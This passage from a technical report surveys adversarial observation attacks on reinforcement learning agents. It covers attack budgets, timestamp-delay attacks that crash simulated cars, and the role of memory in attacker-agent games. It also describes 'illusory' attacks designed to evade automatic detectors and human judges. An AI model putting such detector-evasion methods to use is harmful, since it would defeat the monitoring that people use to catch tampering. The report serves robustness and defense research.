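The attacker can also face a limit on its total activity. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count the attacked steps. A switch *b*(*t*) is 1 if the attacker perturbs the observation at step *t* and 0 if it leaves it alone, and the total may not exceed a budget Γ:

$$\bar s(t)=s(t)+b(t)\,\delta(t),\qquad b(t)\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_t b(t)\le\Gamma$$

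An attacker that interferes at only some steps is harder to notice than one that interferes at every step, and most steps do not matter to the outcome. In the video game Pong, a false image has no consequence while the ball is far from the agent's paddle, but the same kind of change just before the ball arrives makes the agent move down instead of up and miss.

The best set of steps to attack is hard to find, because an episode of *L* steps has 2ᴸ possible choices of when to attack, and every attack changes what happens afterwards. Lin and colleagues attack only when the difference between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold, since a strong preference suggests that the choice matters. In five Atari games, this lowered the reward as much as attacking at every step, with about a quarter as many attacks. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement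 Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), Kos and Song attack when the agent's estimate of its future reward is high.

Trained attackers need even fewer steps. *Less is More* (2024) trains one against simulated driving agents and limits how many steps it can attack per episode. In most cases, the car crashed in more than 70 per cent of episodes after three or four attacked steps, about a tenth of the episode. The attacker typically attacked only about three steps even when the limit allowed many more.

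A budget Γ on the number of perturbed steps and a bound ε̄ on the rate of change favour opposite kinds of error. A constant offset satisfies every ε̄ but perturbs every step, so it breaks any Γ smaller than the episode length. An isolated spike of size ε uses one unit of Γ but breaks any ε̄ smaller than ε. With ε̄ = ε/5, an attacker that starts from zero must perturb nine steps in a row to reach ε and return to zero. An agent that does well against one of these attackers may therefore be poorly prepared for the other. If both attackers also keep every perturbation within ε, the per-step model includes all their sequences, because it allows any perturbation up to ε at each step, including none.

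Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total amount of perturbation and leave its distribution over time to the attacker:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|p(t)\|_2^2}\;\le B$$

Here ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean length. With *B* = 1 and an episode of a thousand steps, the attacker may make a single perturbation of length 1 or a thousand of length 0.03. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses the same budget. If a per-step model limits each perturbation to ε in the same norm, an attack that reaches the limit on all thousand steps has a total length of √1000·ε, or about 32ε. For *B* between ε and 32ε, the episode budget allows a larger single perturbation than the per-step model does, but it excludes a full-size attack on every step.

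Kumar and colleagues chose this budget because it suits a guarantee about the total reward. Earlier work guaranteed that the agent's action at each step stays the same under attack, which gave no useful limit on the total once one step failed. They instead prove a lower limit on the episode's reward for an agent that adds random Gaussian noise to its observations. The limit holds even if the attacker changes some actions and adapts to what it has seen. The hardest case in their proof is an attacker that uses all of *B* on one number in the first observation. The guarantee must hold for every environment, including one in which the whole reward depends on that number, so it gives little information about how much harm a persistent error would do to a particular robot.

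### Old readings in place of altered ones

A delay produces a false observation without any added noise. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, writes a constant delay of τ steps as *o*(*t*) = *s*(*t* − τ), so the agent acts on the state as it was τ steps ago. In the notation used above, the perturbation is

$$p(t)=s(t-\tau)-s(t)$$

When an observation is delayed by τ steps, the perturbation *p* is the difference between the old state and the current one. If the state changes by at most *v* per step, *p* is never larger than τ*v*. From one step to the next, *p* changes by the difference between two single-step movements, one old and one current, which is at most 2*v*. A constant delay is therefore a temporally coupled perturbation with a size bound of ε = τ*v* and a per-step change bound of ε̄ = 2*v*. For a delay of ten steps, ε̄ is ε/5, the ratio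 that Liang and colleagues chose. If the attacker switches the delay on and off, *p* can instead jump by up to τ*v* at each switch.

Xiong and Chang's Split Temporal Adversary (STA) attacks simulated driving agents by switching delays on and off. These agents combine a front camera image with numbers such as speed and planned waypoints. Systems of this kind match messages from different sensors by timestamp without checking whether the contents describe the same moment, so an attacker that tampers with the timestamps or the transmission can insert an old reading. STA keeps a buffer of recent observations and, when it attacks, replaces either the image or the numbers with the version from ten steps earlier, leaving the other up to date.

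At each step, STA decides whether to attack and, if so, which of the two inputs to delay. It receives the current observation, the action the agent would take without an attack and the number of attacks it has left, but has no access to the agent's network or action probabilities. It may attack at most 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps, and it is rewarded only for collisions. The choice of input has no effect when STA does not attack, so training updates the part of STA's network that makes this choice only on steps where an attack took place.

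Xiong and Chang tested STA in the driving simulator CARLA, in one town with dense traffic and clear weather. They compared it with delays at random moments and with a learned attacker that decides when to add small perturbations computed with PGD, a standard gradient method. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Attack | PPO agent | SAC agent | DARRL agent | Vision-language agent |
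|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Random delays, one input | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Random delays, all inputs | 12.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Learned timing, PGD perturbations | 16.8 | 16.8 | 32.2 | 2 |
| STA | 35.6 | 18.2 | 18.6 | 62 |

Against the PPO agent, STA caused more than twice as many collisions as the PGD attacker, with about 24 attacks per episode instead of 29. Random delays did little, which suggests that timing matters more than the delay itself. Against the SAC agent, STA's lead over PGD was only 1.4 percentage points, too small to mean much with 50 episodes for each of five random seeds. PGD perturbations had no effect on an agent built on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, but delayed images made it crash in 62 per cent of episodes.

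The DARRL agent shows the reverse pattern, with far more collisions under PGD than under STA. Although DARRL is a method for making driving agents robust to worst-case perturbations, Xiong and Chang used their own reimplementation and trained every agent on clean observations. The result therefore does not show how robust training against per-step attacks affects vulnerability to delays, but it does show that agents can rank differently under different kinds of attack.

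STA and PGD also have different budgets. PGD must stay within a fixed distance of the true observation, whereas STA's ten-step-old reading may be much further away if the car is moving fast, or identical if the car is standing still. The per-step model with a small ε therefore excludes many of the observations that STA uses. The limit on the number of attacks is also loose, since 30 attacks cover at least 60 per cent of an episode, while the attacks in *Less is More* needed only three or four steps to cause most of their collisions. Whether an old reading would escape notice depends on how it fits with the readings around it. A later section covers attackers that must look statistically normal.

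## When does memory help the attacker or the agent?

Researchers use the word "non-Markovian" for three features of an observation attack. The constraint on the attacker may depend on past perturbations, as with temporally coupled perturbations. The attacker may use memory, choosing its false report from more than the current true state. Or the agent may base its action on past observations as well as the latest one. Each can occur without the others. An attacker constrained separately at each step may still use a long memory, and a temporally coupled attacker may face an agent that reacts only to the current observation.

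Whether memory helps depends on the opponent. A per-step attacker gains nothing from memory against a fixed memoryless agent, but may need it against an agent that has memory.

### A memoryless agent under per-step bounds

Suppose the agent's policy is fixed and Markov. If the true state is *s* and the attacker reports *ŝ*, the next state is *s′* with probability

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

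The right-hand side and the expected reward depend only on the current true state and the current report, and the set *B*(*s*) of permitted reports depends only on the current true state. Two histories that end in the same true state therefore leave the attacker with the same options, with the same consequences.

Memory doesn't help the attacker here, as we can see by working backwards from the end of an episode. At the last step, the attacker picks the report that minimizes the agent's reward, and this choice depends only on the true state. One step earlier, it minimizes the reward at that step plus the value of what follows. That value depends only on the next state, so the choice again depends only on the current state. The same argument applies to every earlier step. In an endless discounted problem, the choice doesn't depend on the number of steps left either, so the attacker needs only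 one fixed report per state.

In their proof, Zhang and colleagues (2020) let the attacker report any state but attach a large penalty to reports outside *B*(*s*). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty above 100 is enough, because the agent's discounted return cannot exceed 100. The optimal attacker then stays within *B*(*s*) and, as in any ordinary MDP, does not need to randomize.

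*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to attackers that can also change the true state, the executed action or the reward. It divides each time step into four sub-steps, one for each kind of interference, and discounts each sub-step by the fourth root of γ. The attacker only needs to remember what has happened since the current time step began. The changes it is allowed to make can depend on earlier events within the same time step but not on previous time steps, so the model does not cover bounds that couple perturbations across time steps.

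When the agent is memoryless, a coupled attacker's memory of its last perturbation gives it no advantage over a per-step attacker. The best memoryless per-step attacker does at least as much damage as any per-step attacker with memory, including every coupled attacker.

### What a coupled attacker has to remember

Under a coupling bound, the attacker's options depend on its previous perturbation as well as the true state. With Hopper's usual limits, an attacker that has just misreported the torso's height by 0.05 must misreport it in the same direction at the next step.

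The remedy is to make the last perturbation part of the state. Write δ for the previous perturbation and δ′ for the one the attacker chooses now. The agent's worst-case value then satisfies

$$\tilde V(s,\delta)=\min_{\substack{\|\delta'\|\le\varepsilon\\ \|\delta'-\delta\|\le\bar\varepsilon}}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s+\delta')\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s',\delta')\bigr]$$

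The choice of δ′ determines the agent's reading *s* + δ′ and also affects the value of the next step, because it limits the attacker's next choice. A perturbation that does little harm now can therefore be worthwhile for the attacker if it brings a more harmful one within reach. At the first step there is no previous perturbation, so only the size limit applies. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the value no longer depends on δ, and the equation reduces to the per-step one.

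When the state is the pair (*s*, δ), the attacker again faces an ordinary MDP, and remembering anything more does not help it. Robust control also expands the state in this way. In the general model of *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024), the controller cannot base its actions directly on the adversary's past moves. To cover problems where each side sees the other's moves, the paper adds the adversary's last move to the state.

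Other constraints require other additions. Using the same reasoning, the table lists them for the rules from the previous section, for a memoryless Hopper agent that observes eleven numbers.

| Rule for the attacker | What it must track besides the true state | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step budget ε only | Nothing | 11 |
| Coupling bound ε̄ | Last perturbation | 22 |
| Coupling bound that grows with past perturbations | Last perturbation and current bound | 23 |
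| Closeness to the mean of the last ten perturbations | Last ten perturbations | 121 |
| At most Γ attacked steps | Attacks left | 12 |
| Total budget *B* for the episode | Budget left | 12 |
| Delay of ten steps, switched on and off | Last ten true states | 121 |

A neural network can handle 22 inputs as easily as 11, but solving the problem exactly on a grid is much harder. With ten levels per input, the per-step problem has 10¹¹ states and the coupled problem has up to 10²².

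Liang and colleagues define the attacker's policy as a function of the current true state, but implement it as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that learns what to remember. The attacker can therefore use earlier states to estimate its last perturbation.

### A fixed agent that remembers

When an agent uses past observations, an attacker can do more damage by remembering its own past perturbations, even under the per-step model. For example, suppose a machine's true temperature never changes, and an agent shuts the machine down whenever two successive readings differ by more than ε. A deterministic attacker that sees only the true temperature must report the same false reading every time, so the agent never shuts the machine down. An attacker that remembers its last perturbation can alternate between +ε and −ε. Successive readings then differ by 2ε, so the agent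 shuts the machine down after every reading but the first.

A coupled attacker with ε̄ = 1.5ε can do the same by alternating between +0.75ε and −0.75ε. Although it has fewer sequences to choose from than the memoryless per-step attacker, it beats that attacker because it has more information. Randomizing can also help a memoryless attacker. One that chooses between +ε and −ε by coin toss produces a change in half of all cases, so the result that a deterministic attacker suffices no longer holds either.

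The general argument treats the agent's memory as part of the attacker's surroundings. Suppose the agent carries a memory *m*, updates it with each reading, and chooses its action from it:

$$m(t)=f\bigl(m(t-1),\hat s(t)\bigr),\qquad a(t)\sim\pi(\cdot\mid m(t))$$

When the agent has memory, a perturbed observation can affect its later actions as well as its next one. The true state *s* and the agent's memory *m* together contain everything that matters for the future, so the attacker faces an ordinary MDP whose states are the pairs (*s*, *m*). If a coupling bound limits each perturbation based on the previous one, the state must also include the last perturbation.

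In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, the recurrent agents used an LSTM with 64 units, which carries two vectors of 64 numbers from step to step. For Hopper, the attacker's full state would have 139 numbers, or 150 with a coupling bound. An attacker that knows the agent's network can calculate the agent's memory *m*, because it knows every report it has sent. Otherwise, it has to estimate *m* from the history. Zhang and colleagues therefore used LSTM attackers against LSTM agents, so that a weak attacker would not make these agents look more robust than they were.

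If the agent remembers everything, *m* is the whole history of reports and actions. The attacker's problem is still an MDP, but its number of states grows with every step.

### Why the agent gains from memory

When the attacker is fixed and the agent adapts, Zhang and colleagues showed that an observation attack leaves the agent with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent never sees the true state, only an observation that depends on it, and the probability of each observation is the probability that the attacker sends it. This is harder than a Markov game in which a fixed opponent pushes the robot directly, because that opponent becomes part of the environment's dynamics and the agent faces an ordinary MDP.

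In a POMDP, past observations and actions help the agent infer the true state. Suppose an agent in a corridor starts in cell 3 and moves one cell to the right. If the attacker then reports cell 5, an agent without memory plans from cell 5, but one that remembers its start and move knows it is in cell 4.

Zhang and colleagues showed that memory can help an attacked agent in a small gridworld with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The attacker could report any of the four neighbouring cells instead of the true one. Without an attack, the best ordinary policy walked to the target, but under the optimal attack it repeatedly ran into a trap. The policy was an exact table with one action per cell, so the quirks of neural networks did not cause the failure. A POMDP solver then computed a controller to counter this attacker. The controller used eight internal states as memory and came close to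 the full reward.

The solver computed this controller against one known attacker. A new attacker trained against the controller might find other weaknesses, so ATLA keeps alternating between training the attacker and training the agent. Exact POMDP solvers also cannot handle robots like Hopper, so Zhang and colleagues gave the ATLA agent an LSTM and trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps, letting it learn what to remember.

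The table separates the effect of memory from the effect of training against an attacker. Each score is the lowest average reward under six types of attack, for the median of 21 trained agents.

| Task | Plain PPO, no memory | Plain PPO with LSTM | ATLA, no memory | ATLA with LSTM | SA regularizer, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 2,908 |
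| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 3,028 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 | 2,511 |

Giving the agent memory without adversarial training barely helped. Training only on true observations gives an agent no incentive to check them against earlier ones. Adding an LSTM to ATLA raised the score on all four tasks, by 45 per cent on Walker2d but only 15 per cent on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah gain is small compared with the variation between episodes, which had a standard deviation of 1,488 with the LSTM and 2,097 without it.

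On HalfCheetah and Ant, a smoothness penalty without memory protected the agent better than ATLA with an LSTM. The Ant agent observes 111 numbers. An attacker can exploit how sharply the network reacts to each of them, and remembering earlier readings does not make the network smoother.

McMahan and colleagues proved that finding the agent's best defense is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, and that even approximating it is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. If the attacker can change states, actions and rewards but not observations, the agent can compute its best memoryless defense efficiently. The attacker can always efficiently compute its optimal reply to a fixed memoryless agent.

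### No policy is best from every starting state

If both sides can adapt and remember, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, where each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. In September 2026, researchers published the first algorithm that computes approximate Nash equilibria for SA-MDPs. They also proved that an equilibrium always exists when the states, actions and reports are finite and the starting-state probabilities are known. The highest return the agent can guarantee then equals the lowest return the attacker can hold it to, so it does not matter which side commits to its strategy first.

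The probabilities of the starting states matter because memory does not remove an obstacle that Zhang and colleagues found for Markov policies in 2020. Their environment has three states and two actions. Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and earns a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3. Action 2 moves the agent from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, and earns a reward of 1 only when taken in state 1. All other rewards are 0. The attacker can report any state as any other. With γ = 0.99, the best possible return is 100.

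An agent that knows its starting state can earn the full 100 while ignoring every report. From state 2 or 3, it repeats action 1 forever. From state 1, it takes action 2 once and action 1 from then on, so it must remember that it has taken its first step.

No single policy does this for all three starting states. An agent that always takes action 1 earns 0 from state 1 and 100 from the others. One that tosses a coin at every step earns 50 from each. A policy that is best from every state would have to earn at least 50 from state 1 and 100 from states 2 and 3. The proof that no such policy exists, even with unlimited memory, has three steps:

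1. To earn anything from state 1, the agent must at some point take action 2 there. Suppose the attacker reports truthfully. The agent then sees "state 1" over and over, takes action 1 for a while, and after some number of reports, *n*, takes action 2 with positive probability for the first time.
2. Now suppose that the true state is 3 and the attacker reports "state 1" every time. The agent sees exactly the same history, so it behaves in exactly the same way. It stays in state 3 until the *n*-th report, and then takes action 2 with positive probability.
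3. In state 3, action 2 earns nothing and moves the agent away. Its expected return from state 3 is therefore below 100.

Memory can help the agent only if different true states produce different histories. Here the attacker can keep those histories identical indefinitely.

### A game in which the attacker's memory costs the agent

The same researchers built a small game to measure what memory is worth. The agent chooses A or B. After A, the true state is 2 or 3 with equal probability. After B, it is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The attacker then reports a state. It may report state 1 as 1 or 2, state 2 as 2 or 3, and state 3 as 3 or 1. Finally, the agent chooses A, B or C and receives the payoff in the table. (A first move of C costs the agent 10, so it never chooses it.)

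| True state | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The agent wants to play B in state 2 and a safe action in the other states. An attacker that remembers the agent's first move can make the reports useless. After A, it always reports "3", which it is allowed to do in both state 2 and state 3. The agent learns nothing, so it does best with B, which earns 2 or −2 with equal probability and averages 0. After B, the attacker always reports "2", and the agent again does best with B and averages 0. The agent can also guarantee an average of 0 by playing B at the end whatever the report, so the value of the game is 0 when both sides have memory.

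This attack requires the attacker to report state 2 falsely after A and truthfully after B. An attacker without memory must use the same rule in both cases, and the best it can do is report state 2 truthfully half the time. It always reports state 1 as "2" and state 3 as "3".

Suppose the agent started with A. A quarter of the time it sees "2", knows that the state is 2, and earns 2 with B. The rest of the time it sees "3", and the state is 3 with probability 2/3. Playing C then earns 0 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3, for an average of −1/3, while B would average −2/3. The total is

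$$\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac34\cdot\bigl(-\tfrac13\bigr)=\tfrac14$$

After B, the calculation is the same with the reports "2" and "3" exchanged. The agent would do better after A if the attacker reported state 2 truthfully more often, and better after B if the attacker did so less often. The researchers checked every memoryless rule and found none that holds the agent below 0.25, which they give as the value of Markov play.

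The figure of 0.25 is for an attacker that commits to its rule and an agent that then replies. An agent that remembers its first move can guarantee 0.25 without knowing the rule. It tosses a coin between A and B. After A, it plays B if the report is "2" and C otherwise. After B, it plays B if the report is "3" and A otherwise. If the attacker reports state 2 truthfully with probability *q*, the agent earns 1.5*q* − 0.5 after A and 1 − 1.5*q* after B. These average to 0.25 for every *q*, however the attacker reports states 1 and 3.

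An agent without memory can guarantee an average payoff of only 0. Memory doesn't help an attacker against such an agent, so a memoryless attacker can also hold it to 0. The next table gives the highest average payoff that the agent can guarantee in each case.

| | Attacker without memory | Attacker with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without memory | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with memory | 0.25 | 0 |

In this game, memory helps the attacker only if the agent also has memory, and it helps the agent only if the attacker has none. An agent that plans for a memoryless attacker can lose badly to one with memory. The coin-tossing strategy, for example, earns −0.5 against such an attacker, which is worse than ignoring the reports.

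### Computing an equilibrium

The algorithm treats the SA-MDP as a one-sided partially observable game, in which the attacker sees everything and the agent sees only the reports and its own actions. Existing solvers for such games assume that both players move at the same time, but in an SA-MDP the attacker sends its report first and the agent then acts.

The researchers therefore split each time step into two half-steps. The attacker chooses a report in the first, and the agent chooses its action in the second. In each half-step, the other player's only move does nothing. Each half-step is discounted by √γ, so a full step is still discounted by γ. Because the reward arrives in the second half-step, it is discounted by an extra √γ, and the algorithm divides it by √γ to compensate. This raises the reward by about 0.5 per cent when γ = 0.99. Every strategy in the original game then corresponds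 to exactly one strategy in the new game, with the same expected return.

The solver works with beliefs. A belief gives the probability of each true state, based on the agent's history and on the attacker's strategy. In the game above, the belief after A and the report "3" was 2/3 for state 3 and 1/3 for state 2. For each belief, the solver keeps two estimates of the game's value:

- The lower bound is a return that some known strategy guarantees to the agent.
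- The upper bound is a return to which some known strategy of the attacker can hold the agent.

The solver repeatedly plays the game forward from the initial belief. At each belief, it solves a small one-step game by linear programming, using the current bounds on the value of later play, and tightens both bounds. It then follows the report and action whose bounds are too far apart, giving more weight to likely ones. It stops when the gap at the initial belief falls below a chosen tolerance. The two strategies behind the bounds form an approximate equilibrium, and the remaining gap limits how much either side could gain by changing its strategy. In the game above, the solver found the value 0 with an error of about 10⁻⁸.

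The attacker's permitted reports may depend on anything the attacker can see, as long as the agent's options don't reveal what is hidden from the agent. The same method could therefore handle a coupled attacker if the last perturbation were added to the true state, although this would enlarge the state space. In the published experiments, the permitted reports depend only on the current state.

### Atari Freeway and the cost of exact solutions

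The largest practical test used Freeway, an Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The test covered twelve decisions, each held for 30 frames. In the standard game, the agent could succeed by learning a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen, so no observation attack could harm it. The researchers therefore started the game at random in one of two situations that the attacker could make look like each other. The attacker could change each screen by a Euclidean distance of up to 500, or about 2.7 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly.

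Without an attacker, the agent's value was 0.857. An attacker reduced it to 0.817 when both sides had memory (the solver's bounds differed by less than 0.0003) and to about 0.759 when neither did. Giving both sides memory thus reduced the agent's loss from about 0.098 to 0.040, probably because an agent with memory can notice when a report does not fit the earlier ones.

The small game gave the opposite result. Its value was 0 when both sides used memory and 0.25 under Markov play. The researchers note that memory can raise or lower the value. The Freeway test is also narrow, because they chose its two starting situations for the attacker's ability to make the agent confuse them.

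Freeway took only two seconds to solve because many of its histories lead to equivalent situations. Random games with four actions show the usual cost:

| Time steps | States | Solution time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | under 0.01 s |
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 s |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 s |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 s |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 s |

The researchers estimate that every two extra steps multiply the computing time by 20 to 30, and growth is even faster in the last two rows. Computer memory is the tighter limit, since the ten-step game already needed 8.6 gigabytes. Even at a factor of 20, a twenty-step game would take more than 200 years on the same processor core, and a Hopper episode lasts a thousand steps.

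Longer tasks need approximate methods, such as recurrent networks trained against each other or PSRO, which builds a population of strategies for each side. These methods can be used on robots, but they don't provide the two bounds that show how far a solution is from equilibrium.

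## What if the attacker must look statistically normal?

When STA starts to delay a car's camera, the car seems to jump backwards. An agent that compares each reading with earlier ones could notice this, and so could a human supervisor.

The limit ε on perturbation size began as a proxy for being hard to notice. Researchers took it from image recognition, where a person cannot see tiny changes to a picture's pixels. *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, a workshop abstract, points out that the proxy fails for agents that act over time, because the false readings do not follow from the agent's own actions. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits how far the agent's whole experience may depart from normal.

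### A constraint on whole episodes

Call the sequence of readings and actions in one episode a trajectory, τ. Let *P*(τ) be its probability without an attack and *Q*(τ) its probability under attack, for the same agent. An illusory attack minimizes the agent's return subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\ \le\ \kappa$$

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Franzmeyer and colleagues write ε for the threshold, but this report uses κ to avoid confusion with the per-step budget. At κ = 0 the attack is a "perfect" illusory attack. The attacker needs to remember the agent's past readings and actions, since they determine which reading would look normal next.

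The KL divergence limits how well any test can detect the attack. Suppose the agent looks at one episode and decides whether to raise an alarm. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing an attack. Among all tests with a given α, the one with the smallest β compares *P*(τ) with *Q*(τ) and raises the alarm when *Q*(τ) is large enough relative to *P*(τ). Even this test must satisfy

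$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between the alarm's distribution without an attack and its distribution under one. If the alarm depends only on the trajectory, this divergence cannot exceed the one between the trajectory distributions. With κ = 0.05 and a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, no test can detect more than about 12 per cent of attacked episodes. With κ = 0 and the same false alarm rate, every test detects exactly 3 per cent of them, so an alarm gives no information about whether an attack occurred.

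These limits apply to a single episode, but the divergences of independent episodes add up. After 20 episodes at κ = 0.05, the total divergence is 1, and the ceiling on detection rises from 12 to 69 per cent. An attacker that doesn't know how long the agent will collect evidence can be sure of avoiding detection only at κ = 0.

The order of *P* and *Q* also matters. If an attacker produces physically impossible readings in 5 per cent of episodes and behaves normally in the rest, the divergence is only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, even though any impossible reading proves that something is wrong. In the reverse order, the divergence would be infinite. A small κ therefore makes detection rare but still allows blatant errors. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025), which uses the KL divergence in the same role in control theory, says that it may be a poor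 measure of stealth over a finite period. Researchers use it mainly because the error rates of the best test are hard to calculate.

### Two starting states

Franzmeyer and colleagues use a one-step problem to illustrate what an attacker gives up by staying hidden. The true state is 1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3. The agent sees a report of the state and chooses between two actions, one of which is right in each state. Suppose the right action earns a reward of 2 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2, and the wrong action earns 0. If the reports are truthful, an agent that trusts them earns an average reward of 2/3 + 1/3 = 1.

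An unconstrained attacker always reports the wrong state, so the agent earns 0. But the agent then sees "1" two thirds of the time instead of one third, and could notice this over many episodes. To keep the frequencies normal, the attacker can misreport state 1 every time and state 2 half the time. The agent then sees "1" with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. It earns something only when the state is 2 and the report is true, which gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

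The next table adds an attack between these two. In every attacked case the attacker always misreports state 1.

| How often the attacker misreports state 2 | How often the agent sees "1" | KL divergence | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the time | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Three quarters of the time | 1/2 | 0.057 | 1/12 |
| Always | 2/3 | 0.23 | 0 |

The attacker can do most of the damage without becoming easier to detect, but the damage depends on the agent trusting the reports. With these payoffs, an agent that ignores them and always takes the action that is right in state 1 earns 2/3 under any of the attacks. An agent may therefore be able to defend against an attack it cannot detect.

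### Steering an imaginary robot

In longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues build a perfect attack by simulating a second episode. The simulation starts from the mirror image of the true starting state, which is equally likely in their tasks, so the first reading looks normal. The attacker then feeds each of the agent's actions into the simulator and reports the simulated state to the agent. The agent sees an ordinary episode in which it does well, while its actions move a real robot that is in a different state.

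An attacker can look statistically normal only if the environment has some randomness. If every episode starts in the same state and the dynamics are deterministic, the agent's actions determine what it should see next, and any false reading will differ from that. In an earlier version of the paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues proved that some environments allow no perfect illusory attack.

They therefore also trained attackers that may deviate slightly from the environment's dynamics. The algorithm penalizes the attacker for detectability and raises the penalty's weight whenever the attack exceeds its threshold. Because the KL divergence over whole trajectories is too hard to estimate in these tasks, the penalty uses the squared distance between each reading and the simulator's prediction from the previous reading and action, averaged over the last 50 steps. The experiments thus test an approximation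 of the constraint.

### Experiments with an automatic detector

The tests covered two simple balancing tasks, Pendulum and CartPole, and shortened versions of Hopper and HalfCheetah with 300 steps per episode. The agents learned without attacks, and their policies then stayed fixed. Each result is an average over 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. At each step, every trained attacker could change the scaled observation by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.2.

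The detector was PEDM, a set of neural networks that learn to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. It scores each step by how wrong the prediction was. A second rule, CUSUM, adds up the excess over normal scores and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. Franzmeyer and colleagues set that limit so that 3 per cent of normal episodes trigger an alarm. Each cell in the table gives the agent's reward, then the percentage of episodes that the detector flagged. The standard attack is the trained attacker that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021.

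| Task | No attack | Standard attack | Illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189, 3.2% | −1,387, 100% | −980, 3.6% | −1,205, 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500, 3.2% | 9, 100% | 11, 3.7% | 30, 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595, 3.1% | −1,644, 100% | −241, 0% | 6, 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958, 2.8% | −762, 96% | −261, 1.6% | 679, 3.1% |

The detector caught almost every standard attack but flagged illusory attacks about as rarely as it flagged normal episodes. On CartPole, the illusory attack did almost as much damage as the standard attack. On HalfCheetah, it still left the agent with a negative reward, but the standard attack did far more damage.

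The perfect attacks had a larger budget, 1 instead of 0.2, and how much they reduced reward varied with the task. Pendulum starts at any angle, so the mirror image can be far from the true state. Hopper always starts in nearly the same position, which probably explains why its agent kept 71 per cent of its reward.

With a budget reduced to 0.05, the standard attacker still triggered the detector in between 76 and 100 per cent of its episodes, depending on the task. The illusory attack with the same budget triggered almost no alarms and cut CartPole's reward from 500 to 13.

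Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the illusory attack's threshold to the detector's sensitivity on each task. The low detection rates therefore apply to an attacker tuned to one known detector, and a different detector might catch more. When the researchers counted an attacker's gain as zero in every flagged episode, the illusory attack did the most damage on average. This scoring assumes that an alarm comes in time to prevent all harm. Under the standard attack, CartPole's pole falls after about nine steps, so an alarm would have to come sooner to be useful.

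### Ten human judges

Ten graduate students who did not know the purpose of the study watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole. They first saw a normal example of each task and then judged whether each clip showed the same system. They marked the clip as different in

- 34 per cent of clips without an attack,
- 32 per cent of clips with an illusory attack,
- 81 per cent of clips with the standard attack, and
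- 83 per cent of clips with an attack that Kumar and colleagues had used, which works only on CartPole.

The students' responses to normal clips and clips with illusory attacks were statistically indistinguishable. But the study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference, and the students misjudged about a third of the normal clips. The CartPole clips lasted only ten frames, and for this study the illusory attacker had an extra penalty on the largest deviation in any single reading. An experienced operator watching a familiar machine for an hour might detect the attacks more reliably.

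### Why detection, and not only robustness?

Franzmeyer and colleagues argue for detectors partly because the usual defenses weaken as the budget grows. They tested two defenses against standard attacks: Kumar and colleagues' randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the observations, and adversarial training with ATLA. At a budget of 0.05, smoothing improved performance under attack by 61 per cent on average compared with an undefended agent, but at 0.2 the gain fell to 15 per cent. ATLA gained only 10 per cent at the smaller budget and 8 per cent at the larger.

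Together with the detection results, this suggests that a robust policy can handle small perturbations and an alarm can handle large ones. Neither covers illusory attacks. These results are from 2024 and cover two defenses from 2021, not the stronger per-step defenses of 2025 and 2026.

### Later detectors

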